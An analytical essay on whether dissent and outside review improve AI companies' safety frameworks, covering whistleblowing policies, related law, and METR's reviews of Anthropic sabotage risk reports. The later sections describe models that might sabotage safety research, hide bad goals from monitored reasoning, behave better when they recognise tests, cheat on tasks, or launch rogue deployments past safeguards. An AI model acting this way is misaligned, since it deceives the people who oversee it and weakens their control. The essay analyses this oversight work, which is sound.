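Field studies are more realistic than laboratory experiments but worse at showing cause and effect. *Minority dissent and team innovation* (Carsten De Dreu and Michael West, 2001) measured how often a minority of members openly opposed the majority in self-managed and cross-functional teams, and how much all members took part in decisions. Teams with more minority dissent produced more innovations, but only if participation was high, so a team whose leader decides alone apparently gains little from a member who objects.

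Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that such studies rely on people's memories of how much their group disagreed. Someone who believes that debate helps teams may remember more debate in a team that did well. Innovation also differs from avoiding a catastrophic mistake, because a team that tries many new ideas can do well even if most of them fail, but a safety framework may have to prevent a single failure.

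Peer review is a closer parallel to outside criticism of a framework, because reviewers comment on a document and its authors revise it. Steven Goodman and co-authors (1994) compared 111 papers before and after peer review and editing at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Forty-four experts, who did not know which version they had, scored the papers on 34 aspects of quality. The average score rose by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. The papers improved most in how they discussed their limitations, how far they generalised, how they reported statistical uncertainty and how strongly they worded their conclusions. Weaker papers improved more than stronger ones.

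The effect is modest, and some of it must be due to the editors. The study included only papers the journal had already decided to publish, so it also misses the errors that reviewers catch by getting a paper rejected. Still, review improved the caveats more than anything else, which is roughly what we would expect it to do for a risk report if the absorption view is right. A defender of the improvement view could fairly answer that a well-placed caveat matters a lot when readers use the document to judge whether a model is safe.

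Reviewers are less reliable at finding serious faults. Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found an average of two. In a Cochrane review, Tom Jefferson and colleagues (2007) found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research, but noted that a lack of good studies does not show that peer review fails. One favourable outside review therefore does not prove that a company's framework has no major faults.

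### Objections at NASA and the nuclear regulator

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would fail in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence on a conference call. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, then returned and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

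The engineers were sincere, expert and right, but that was evidently not enough. Part of the problem was that nobody presented the evidence in its strongest form. Among past flights with O-ring damage, there was no obvious relation between damage and temperature, because damage had occurred on both warm and cold days. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the undamaged flights, and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. As in a hidden profile, the organisation had the decisive facts but did not put them together. Unlike the students choosing a pilot, it failed to do so even during a heated disagreement.

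The most senior officials responsible for the launch also never learned that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains such failures partly by structural secrecy, the loss of information between departments and ranks even when nobody is trying to hide anything. A specialist's doubt becomes a line in a summary, and the summary gets shorter at each level. Vaughan also argues that NASA had come to treat O-ring damage as normal over several years, because each flight that returned safely made the next one look acceptable. On her account, the managers mostly followed the rules, so replacing them with more conscientious people might have changed little.

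NASA lost a second shuttle in a similar way. In January 2003, foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers made three requests for images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The accident investigation board found that managers had required the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. The engineers could not prove this without the images, which the managers would not request without proof. An AI company could put its critics in the same position if it asked them to show that a model was dangerous before it would pay for the tests that might show it.

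Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can formally object to a management decision, agency practice or policy position by filing a differing professional opinion, even if no rule has been broken. A panel reviews the opinion, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. In 2013, Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon power plant in California, filed an opinion arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The NRC rejected his opinion and then his appeal, and the plant kept running.

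It is hard to judge the process from a case like this, because Peck may have been wrong or the agency may have been unwilling to close a large power plant. Counting successful opinions would not settle the matter either, because a well-run agency might resolve its strongest objections informally and leave mostly weak ones for the panels. The process does require the agency to give objectors a written answer, which the engineers at NASA did not get.

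### What carries over to a framework team

The problem of scattered facts very likely affects framework teams too. One person may know that a biology test has become too easy, another that a safeguard will take six months to build, and a third that a planned threshold will be hard to measure. If they all favour the same draft, they may never mention them. The pilot experiment suggests that a company should choose people who disagree and collect their opinions separately before the meeting. Both measures take little effort, and the mechanism behind them doesn't depend on the participants being students.

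The size of the effect does not carry over to teams writing AI safety frameworks. The experimenters told the students that one candidate was clearly the best and that the group had enough information to identify that candidate. A framework team has no such assurance, and some of the relevant facts may not exist yet. The students also had no manager, no launch date and nothing to lose by disagreeing, and the reward for a correct answer was a chance to win a music voucher. Fear of a superior or a large financial stake in the outcome would probably weaken the benefits of dissent.

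Some disagreements about frameworks are about values rather than facts. Two people could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, or whether a company should pause while its competitors continue. Pooling information can clarify such a dispute, but it can't resolve it the way counting a pilot's strengths and weaknesses can resolve a disagreement about the pilot.

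Timing is another important difference. The students had preferences before they talked, but they had not announced a decision or spent money on it. A company often hears objections to a threshold when a model near that threshold is already in training, and objections to a risk report when the model is already in use. If the absorption view is right, dissent will do little at that stage. Most of these experiments cannot test this because their groups were free to choose anything. The study of failing investments comes closest, and its more successful groups had both real disagreement and a procedure for voicing it.

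## Do objections inside a company reach the people who decide?

An objection can improve a decision only if it reaches someone with the power to change it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies that give worried employees a formal way to reach senior leaders, and sometimes the board. These policies do more for employees who think the company broke a rule than for those who think a rule is wrong. Neither company promises a reasoned answer to employees who object to a rule itself. It is hard to tell how well the channels work, because companies publish almost nothing about how often staff use them or what happens afterwards.

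### Reporting a broken rule at Anthropic

An Anthropic employee who believes the company skipped an evaluation before releasing a model first has to work out whether any rule required it. This used to be easier, because early versions of the policy set a fixed interval between evaluations and named some of the tests. Anthropic now writes that it cannot specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It does commit to documenting capability and alignment evaluations for every model that a risk report covers. The employee probably has a breach to report if the company ran no test at all for some danger, but she may only have a criticism of its methods if it ran three tests and left out a fourth.

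In February 2026, Anthropic gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations before accusing anyone, and it posted the revised reporting policy publicly on March 24. An informal question might quickly clear up a misunderstanding, but it might also give someone the chance to talk an employee out of a justified complaint.

If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can file a formal report, with or without her name. Anthropic takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns. Her report would normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders.

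Anthropic then has to investigate promptly, correct the problem if she is right, and keep a record of the report and what the investigation found. The quarterly update to the Board has to cover reports that investigators rejected as well as those they upheld, so directors can ask why a report was rejected. But the model may have been in use for weeks before the Board hears of the report. Anthropic has to tell the Board sooner only if it has confirmed the report and the breach involves a material safety risk. In that case it may also tell the public, but doesn't have to.

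The weakest point in this process is the officer's mix of duties. He approves decisions to develop and release models, decides what the policy means, and receives complaints that someone has broken it. If he had agreed that the team could skip the evaluation, he would be investigating his own decision. Anthropic partly addresses this by sending any report about the officer's conduct to at least one member of the Board. Under the version AIWI described in December 2025, such reports went to Anthropic's President, so the current rule takes them further from management. But the rule helps only if the employee knows that the officer was involved, and she may know only that the test results are missing.

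Anthropic's promise not to retaliate is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so punishing an employee for reporting a concern would itself be a breach that she or a colleague could report. Anthropic doesn't promise in the policy to tell her what the investigation found.

### Objecting to a rule at Anthropic

Suppose one of her colleagues thinks the threshold for automated research is too high. One of its two conditions is that a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. He thinks the danger starts when models can do half of their work. He objects to the policy itself, so he has no breach to report.

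Anthropic lists three channels for staff concerns about AI safety: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, the anonymous channel for possible breaches, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The forum fits his objection best. Anthropic says staff who use any of the three are protected against retaliation, but it does not specify who has to read a suggestion in the forum or whether anyone has to answer it.

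His objection may get further if he raises it as a comment on a risk report. Anthropic's experts write a draft, and the company asks staff, and usually trusted outsiders, to point out weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The report and the staff comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the plans for the model can go ahead. After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the staff comments.

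This procedure guards against one of the failures behind the Challenger accident, in which the most senior officials never learned that engineers had objected. At Anthropic, the two executives who receive the comments are also the people who can propose a change to the policy. Anthropic doesn't specify whether they get every comment in full or a summary, which could matter a great deal if hundreds of people respond.

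The procedure still fits this employee's objection awkwardly, because the company is asking what is wrong with the report and he thinks the report correctly applies a bad rule. He could argue instead that the report relies too heavily on the threshold when it concludes that the risk is low. Even then, Anthropic commits only to collecting his comment and passing it on. It "may" use the feedback to improve the report, and nobody has to tell him why they disagree.

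The Board is also limited in what it can do with his comment, because the directors receive it after the executives have decided. The exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. The Board and the Trust must then approve the risk report themselves, so an objection that persuades them could still stop the plan. The Trust can also request an external review at any time, so a trustee who found the comment convincing could ask for one.

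None of Anthropic's published routes for raising concerns requires anyone to answer a policy objection. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, any employee who files a differing professional opinion gets a decision and can appeal. If Anthropic had a duty to reply, someone would have to write down why the threshold is in the right place, even if executives still disagreed with the objector. A later reviewer could then check that reasoning against what happened. Replying would take staff time, which Anthropic could limit by answering only objections signed by, say, ten employees.

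### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its policy for staff complaints. The original, from OpenAI (2024), opened with employees' responsibility to report misconduct. The current version, from OpenAI (2026), separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which it defines as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm. Contractors and interns can also use the policy. OpenAI encourages people to discuss safety concerns through normal work channels first, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone can escalate to the Compliance team at any time, or use an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line.

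OpenAI handles the two categories differently. For a misconduct report, it aims to acknowledge receipt within two business days and normally gives the reporter an update within 30 days. It also checks that whoever handles the report has no conflict of interest, and interviews the people involved. For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

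OpenAI lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies under misconduct, but noncompliance with its *Preparedness Framework* under safety concerns. An employee's report of a skipped evaluation could fall into either category. If a manager knowingly broke the rule, the report should lead to an investigation. If a team forgot the test, or sincerely believed that the rule did not apply, it may lead only to a review. That is in tension with the *Preparedness Framework*, which promises to track and "appropriately investigate" any reported noncompliance. The word "appropriately" may reconcile the two documents, but an employee reading them would have trouble predicting how OpenAI will handle her complaint.

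The employee who thinks a threshold is too high fares somewhat better at OpenAI than at Anthropic. His objection counts as a safety concern, since OpenAI's examples of such concerns include weak safeguards and new risks from more capable models. Compliance also promises to tell people who raise concerns anonymously when it has finished its review. But Compliance reviews whether the right people made the decision with enough information, not whether they decided correctly. It could find that the Safety Advisory Group had discussed the threshold thoroughly and close the matter without judging whether the threshold is too high. OpenAI tells employees that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong" if a decision was well-intentioned, well-reasoned and properly debated.

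Any large organisation has to work this way, because someone has to make the final decision. The channel is therefore best at catching decisions made without some relevant fact, the failure produced in the hidden-profile experiments. It can do much less about leaders who have all the facts and accept a risk that the employee would not.

### Who can overrule whom

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Leaders can decide without the group, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision. Proposed changes to the framework follow the same process, so an employee who wants to lower a threshold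 has to persuade a group whose advice the chief executive can reject.

The framework does let employees ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. A dissenter can then see whether leaders overruled their advisers, and can object to the actual reasoning. This may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios.

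Much less is public about the other large developers. In January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their whistleblowing policies. Their frameworks add little information. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 version, "appropriate" governance bodies approve the company's response to a dangerous model. It lists three councils as examples, so an employee can't be sure which of them would decide.

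| Company | Who may object, and to what | What the company promises in return | Who decides, and who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff may report breaches of the policy, comment on risk reports and suggest improvements. | An investigation of reported breaches. No stated duty to answer comments or suggestions. | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The Board and Trust must approve some risk reports. |
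| OpenAI | Staff and contractors may report misconduct or raise any good-faith safety concern. | An investigation of misconduct and a less formal review of safety concerns. | The chief executive or a delegate decides, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse the decision. |
| Google DeepMind | No published reporting policy as of January 2026. | Unknown | One or more internal councils, under the February 2025 framework. |
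| Meta and xAI | No published reporting policy as of January 2026. | Unknown | No reporting policy from which to tell how a staff objection reaches a decision-maker. |

Employees at the last three companies may have good channels that outsiders can't see. AIWI doubts that these unpublished systems are stronger than OpenAI's. That is a reasonable guess, because a company with a strong policy has good reason to publish it. Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, suggests that the two published policies could pressure the other companies to follow.

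Outside criticism may have improved OpenAI's policy. AIWI and a group of legal experts assessed the 2024 version and sent OpenAI's leadership 13 recommendations. By AIWI's preliminary count, the 2026 version wholly or partly meets eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before the assessment arrived, so the assessment may not have prompted these changes. Several of the unmet recommendations concern independence. AIWI found no right of appeal, no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome, and little detail on how independent Compliance is from the company's lawyers and executives.

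### Speaking in public

An employee whose objections fail inside the company may want to make them public. Many technology companies have asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company. In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had used such agreements. Two weeks later, the open letter *A Right to Warn* demanded an end to them, TechRepublic reported. OpenAI said it would release former employees from these terms. That July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted workers from speaking about the risks of its technology, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

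Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to silence safety concerns is fairly strong, because it also lets anyone who signs such a clause reveal that the clause exists. If the clause were secret, outsiders could take the signer's silence to mean that they had no complaints.

Confidentiality is a separate obstacle, and probably a larger one for a technical critic. OpenAI (2026) still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A researcher could therefore tell a newspaper that a threshold is too high but might have to leave out the unpublished test results that convinced her. Readers would have to decide whether to believe her or the company without seeing those results.

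### What the law adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

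Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, and the law goes further than the companies' policies. According to AIWI, the Act calls for monthly progress updates to the person who made the report, quarterly reports to officers and directors, a yearly notice telling staff their rights, and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI's policy does not explicitly commit to any of these, although the company may do them in practice. AIWI also notes that OpenAI opens its anonymous channel to everyone, not only the safety staff the Act covers.

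How much SB 53 helps the employee who found a skipped evaluation depends on which document required it. The Act obliges large developers to follow the framework they publish under it. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It does not list automated research, which is one of the main thresholds in the voluntary policy. An employee who reported a missing biology test could probably point to a violation of the Act, but one who reported a missing test of automated research might have to argue that it was also a test for loss of control, and few people would want to risk their job on that argument.

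The colleague who dislikes the threshold has weaker protection. The general risk that a rule will be too lax for some future model is unlikely to count as a specific and substantial danger. He would have a stronger claim if the company already had a model he considered dangerous and the threshold didn't require safeguards for it.

European law comes closest to creating a duty to reply. The EU's Whistleblower Directive gives an organisation seven days to acknowledge an internal report, and generally three months to tell the person who made it what it has done or plans to do, and why. The directive also protects former employees, job applicants, suppliers and shareholders, as OpenAI explains in the European appendix to its policy. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act, from August 2026 under its original timetable. The EU AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel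 since November 2025.

The directive protects people who go to the press only if they have already reported the problem and nobody acted in time, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if they reasonably believe that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. It also covers only reports of breaches of law, so it gives no right to an answer to someone who simply thinks a threshold is too high. The directive is also of little use to researchers in San Francisco.

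Most American employees not covered by California's rules are still protected only if they report something illegal, and even then, reporting it only to the company may not be enough. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, protect only people who have reported to the SEC.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would protect people who report dangers from AI to regulators, Congress or their own managers, even if no law has been broken. Congress had not passed it by January 2026, according to AIWI. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

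### How much staff use the channels

By December 2025, no AI company had published regular figures on the use of its whistleblowing system. AIWI wrote at the time that Anthropic would be the first to do so if it released data on reports and outcomes. Anthropic had given METR some information informally during an outside review, and had committed to monitoring how well its policy works. AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often the people who file them suffer retaliation, and what they say about the process in surveys. The anonymous share may be the most revealing, because people who trust a channel have less reason to hide their names.

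Anthropic was under some pressure when it published its policy, though it may well have wanted to publish anyway. AIWI was probably too generous in praising it as the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. California had passed SB 53 three months earlier, and the law took effect two weeks after AIWI's article. AIWI had also been campaigning for publication since July.

Without figures from AI companies, the best available numbers come from finance, and they are discouraging. AIWI cites SEC data showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, and that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. The two figures cover different groups, but if they covered the same one, people who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator. The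 true difference could be much smaller or larger, but the direction is plausible because a company can't easily punish someone whose report it never hears about.

The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, therefore advises people to avoid internal channels in general, particularly those that company lawyers run. This may be good advice for someone who has found fraud and wants to keep her job, but it is much worse for the quality of safety frameworks. A regulator can punish a company for breaking a law, but only the company can change a badly set threshold, and it can't learn from objections that employees take elsewhere. AIWI recommends that employees consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, which protects them without bypassing the company.

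One public dispute shows why employees might hesitate to raise objections. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, has claimed that a memo he sent to the board about weak security contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI has denied that his concerns were the reason, and outsiders can't settle the question. By his account, the objection reached the people who should have heard it, but colleagues who believe him will be less willing to write to the board themselves, whatever protections the reporting policy offers.

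Some better evidence should arrive from 2027, when SB 53 will require California's Attorney General to start publishing anonymised information each year about the reports that covered employees make to that office. This will leave out everything that staff report only inside their companies, where most objections to a framework begin. Anthropic could supply some of the missing data with little extra work, since it already compiles its reports of noncompliance for the Board every quarter.

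## Does formal review change a company's risk conclusions?

An employee who objects to a risk report may never get an answer, but a formal reviewer usually does, because the company has asked for the criticism. METR has published reviews of several Anthropic risk reports. In two cases it reviewed both an early version and a revision, so outsiders can see some of what Anthropic changed. The company corrected errors, explained some arguments better and altered how it trains its models. None of the reviews led it to change its overall estimate of a risk, but METR agreed with each estimate, so nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do if a reviewer rejected one.

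### The pilot review of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, concluded that the risk of sabotage from the company's model Claude Opus 4 was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a misaligned AI takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might quietly undermine safety research or leave a hidden weakness in code for a future model to use. Anthropic wrote the report, its first of this kind, as practice, since its policy did not yet require one.

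Two groups reviewed Anthropic's Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own safety work, wrote the internal review, and METR wrote the independent one. Anthropic showed both groups all the text it had redacted from the public version (Anthropic, 2025). According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also received sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, internal evidence about its abilities, and a draft of the internal team's review. The draft gave METR a useful starting point for finding weaknesses, but it also made the two reviews less independent of each other.

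Both groups endorsed Anthropic's estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it. METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic reasoned that a model usually has to write out its thinking to carry out a complicated plan, so a plan for sabotage should leave traces that Anthropic can read.

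METR mostly accepted this for complicated plans, but thought a model might be able to recognise a test or hide a bad goal without written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning reveals bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down and still act on them. Harmless-looking reasoning and good test results would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. METR still considered serious sabotage unlikely, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had not behaved this way.

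This objection made it important to know how much such pressure Anthropic had applied. The company first told METR that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not be negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic also says that working with both review teams and drafting the report supported changes to its training, meant to make its models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The exchange with METR is the best evidence in these reviews for the improvement view, because an outsider's specific question led Anthropic to discover that it was mistaken about its own training.

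METR listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier draft of its review, and 9 minor and 3 significant ones in the published version. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim. It found no critical issues, which it defines as those likely to affect the report's main conclusion.

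Anthropic published the report before settling all these disagreements. Its core team did not endorse every concern and thought more discussion could have resolved some, but it considered the subject too timely to wait for consensus on difficult questions. This was probably better for readers, who could see the disagreements instead of a compromise that concealed them. However, Opus 4 had been in public use since May, so the reviewers' comments could not have delayed its release.

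### One report before and after criticism

On February 11, 2026, Anthropic gave METR the next report to review, its *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again rated the sabotage risk as very low but not negligible. METR agreed but had two main objections, which it explains in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

One objection was that Anthropic's tests might miss bad behaviour. Many of the tests used artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work. Anthropic had not investigated in depth how often this happened or how much it mattered. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the company's assessment had not caught. When METR tested how long a task the models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor. The comparison is rough,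 because METR used different equipment and methods of detecting cheating for the two models.

The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. Even a badly misaligned model would pose little risk of sabotage if it couldn't carry out a plan, so a good upper limit would have supported much of the argument.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on February 25 and received a revised report six days later. METR then dropped 2 of its 8 significant issues and 6 of its 15 minor ones. For example, Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would mainly come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and METR had pointed out that they could also come from other stages of training. The second edition of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised report, omits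 this objection. METR also moved from mostly agreeing to agreeing that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce such goals.

METR remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, and its overall verdict did not change. Most of the objections METR dropped were to arguments that were too broad or unexplained, which Anthropic could fix by rewriting. Most of the serious objections that remained required new experiments that Anthropic could hardly have completed in six days, such as checking whether the model recognised tests, or deliberately training it to see how well it could conceal its reasoning.

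Lack of time doesn't explain everything, though. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic stated that its conclusion assumed that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, because another company might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic left this assumption out of the new report. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, but Anthropic didn't include it in the revised report, although doing so would have taken only a sentence or two.

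METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the original version, which is good advice for anyone judging how a company reasons about risk. If METR had published only the second review, readers would have seen a better argument without knowing how much of the improvement came from outside the company.

METR also wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided whether to release the model, so a reviewer working before a release would need stronger evidence of other kinds to be as confident.

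### The survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument about automated research. The February *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. Anthropic's models had done so well on most of its autonomy tests that the results no longer showed the limits of what they could do. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

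Five employees had originally answered differently. According to METR, three had called it likely and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five to clarify their answers, and reported that they had been considering a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it, and that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as negative. The correct result was fifteen negative answers and one missing.

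METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Still, if a company follows up only with employees who gave worrying answers, its results will probably look more reassuring, because nobody asks the other employees whether they were too optimistic.

The available answers caused a larger problem. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous negative result, even though a 40% chance is far too high to rule something out. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting employees enter any percentage. It also wanted a larger sample, and more neutral wording because Anthropic told employees at the start of the survey that it would use the results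 to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would have left a gap in the argument, because AI systems could make progress much faster without fully replacing researchers. They might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose the direction of the research. That faster progress could bring the dangers that Anthropic was trying to rule out.

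METR called the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate a field of research, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so. Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct, but METR's agreement is little reason to trust the process that produced it. A more capable model could get the same reassuring survey result without months of uneventful public use to support it.

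In April 2026, METR prepared a second review that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It removed the significant issue about the missing answer and one minor issue, but kept its objections to the survey's design. Anthropic could fix the count with an edit, but would have to run a new survey to fix the design. METR had already criticised how the company presented this survey in the sabotage report in February, but the company still described it incorrectly afterwards.

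### What Anthropic changed

Rewriting an argument takes far less effort than running an experiment or changing how staff use a model, so the table separates changes to wording, evidence and safeguards. Anthropic said in general terms that it had edited the pilot report in response to its reviewers, but it rarely said which objection led to which change.

| METR's recommendation | What happened next | Kind of change | Credited or matching? |
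|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise redacted information about how models differed (2025) | Anthropic added details to the final pilot report. | Wording | Credited in general terms. METR links this change to its advice. |
| Avoid unnecessary training pressure on written reasoning (2025) | Anthropic changed its training, but later disclosed further problems. | Safeguards | Credited to the drafting and both reviews |
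| Record more incidents (2025) | Anthropic described many incidents in its August 2026 report. | Evidence | Matching |
| Develop harder tests to limit estimates of ability (2025) | Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey in February 2026. | None | Neither |
| Investigate whether models recognise tests (2025 and 2026) | METR still found no in-depth analysis in the revised Opus 4.6 report. | None | Neither |
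| Test the monitoring of AI agents adversarially (2026) | A METR researcher did so at Anthropic. | Safeguards | At most matching |
| Monitor nearly all internal use of Claude Code, up from 10% (2026) | Anthropic reported full coverage of some agent activity by August and partial coverage elsewhere. | Safeguards | Matching |
| Correct the missing survey answer (2026) | METR expected Anthropic to correct it. | Wording | METR links the expected change to its review. |

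The training change is the strongest example, because Anthropic credited the reviews for it and it went beyond the text of a report. But it did not fully solve the problem. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that training had exposed models' reasoning to considerable grading pressure, which METR had warned about.

METR recommended adversarial testing in the review it drafted in February 2026, and its researcher carried out the testing in February and March. But METR reports that an Anthropic employee had initiated the exercise, so the recommendation may have had nothing to do with it. The exercise did lead to better safeguards, because the researcher found several new weaknesses and Anthropic has fixed some of them (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Despite these weaknesses, METR (2026) concluded in a progress report that the models of the time would find it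 very hard to defeat the monitoring.

It is also hard to tell what caused the increase in monitoring. It fits METR's advice, but Anthropic had its own reasons to watch its agents more closely as it gave them more work. The February and August figures may not measure the same activity, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged that its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. METR had warned in its February review that other misbehaviour might have gone undetected, which also suggested a higher risk, but Anthropic kept its rating until after the incidents.

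METR came closer to disputing a conclusion in its later review of the August report. It thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic does not appear to have credited METR when it later said it had met its threshold for automated research.

### METR's assessment of four companies

In all these reviews, METR assessed an argument that Anthropic had written. METR wrote the argument itself for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026. The companies gave METR access to their internal models and told it how they used and monitored those models.

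METR organised its evidence on rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission, around means, motive and opportunity. Means covered the harmful actions agents were able to take, motive covered whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covered whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment needs all three to succeed. METR judged that the agents lacked the means for anything more robust than a small rogue deployment.

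This approach gave METR clearly more editorial independence than the reviews of Anthropic's reports had, despite METR's concessions to the companies over redactions and withdrawal. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice rather than a request for approval, and made only minor changes in response.

METR's independence did not make its influence on the companies easier to see. METR gave each company a private report before writing the public one, and outsiders can't compare a company's view of its risks before and after it read the private report. The pilot therefore provides good evidence about risks across the industry but almost none about how Google, Meta or OpenAI responds to criticism. METR tentatively plans to repeat the pilot in late 2026, which might help if the companies agree to disclose what they changed in the meantime.

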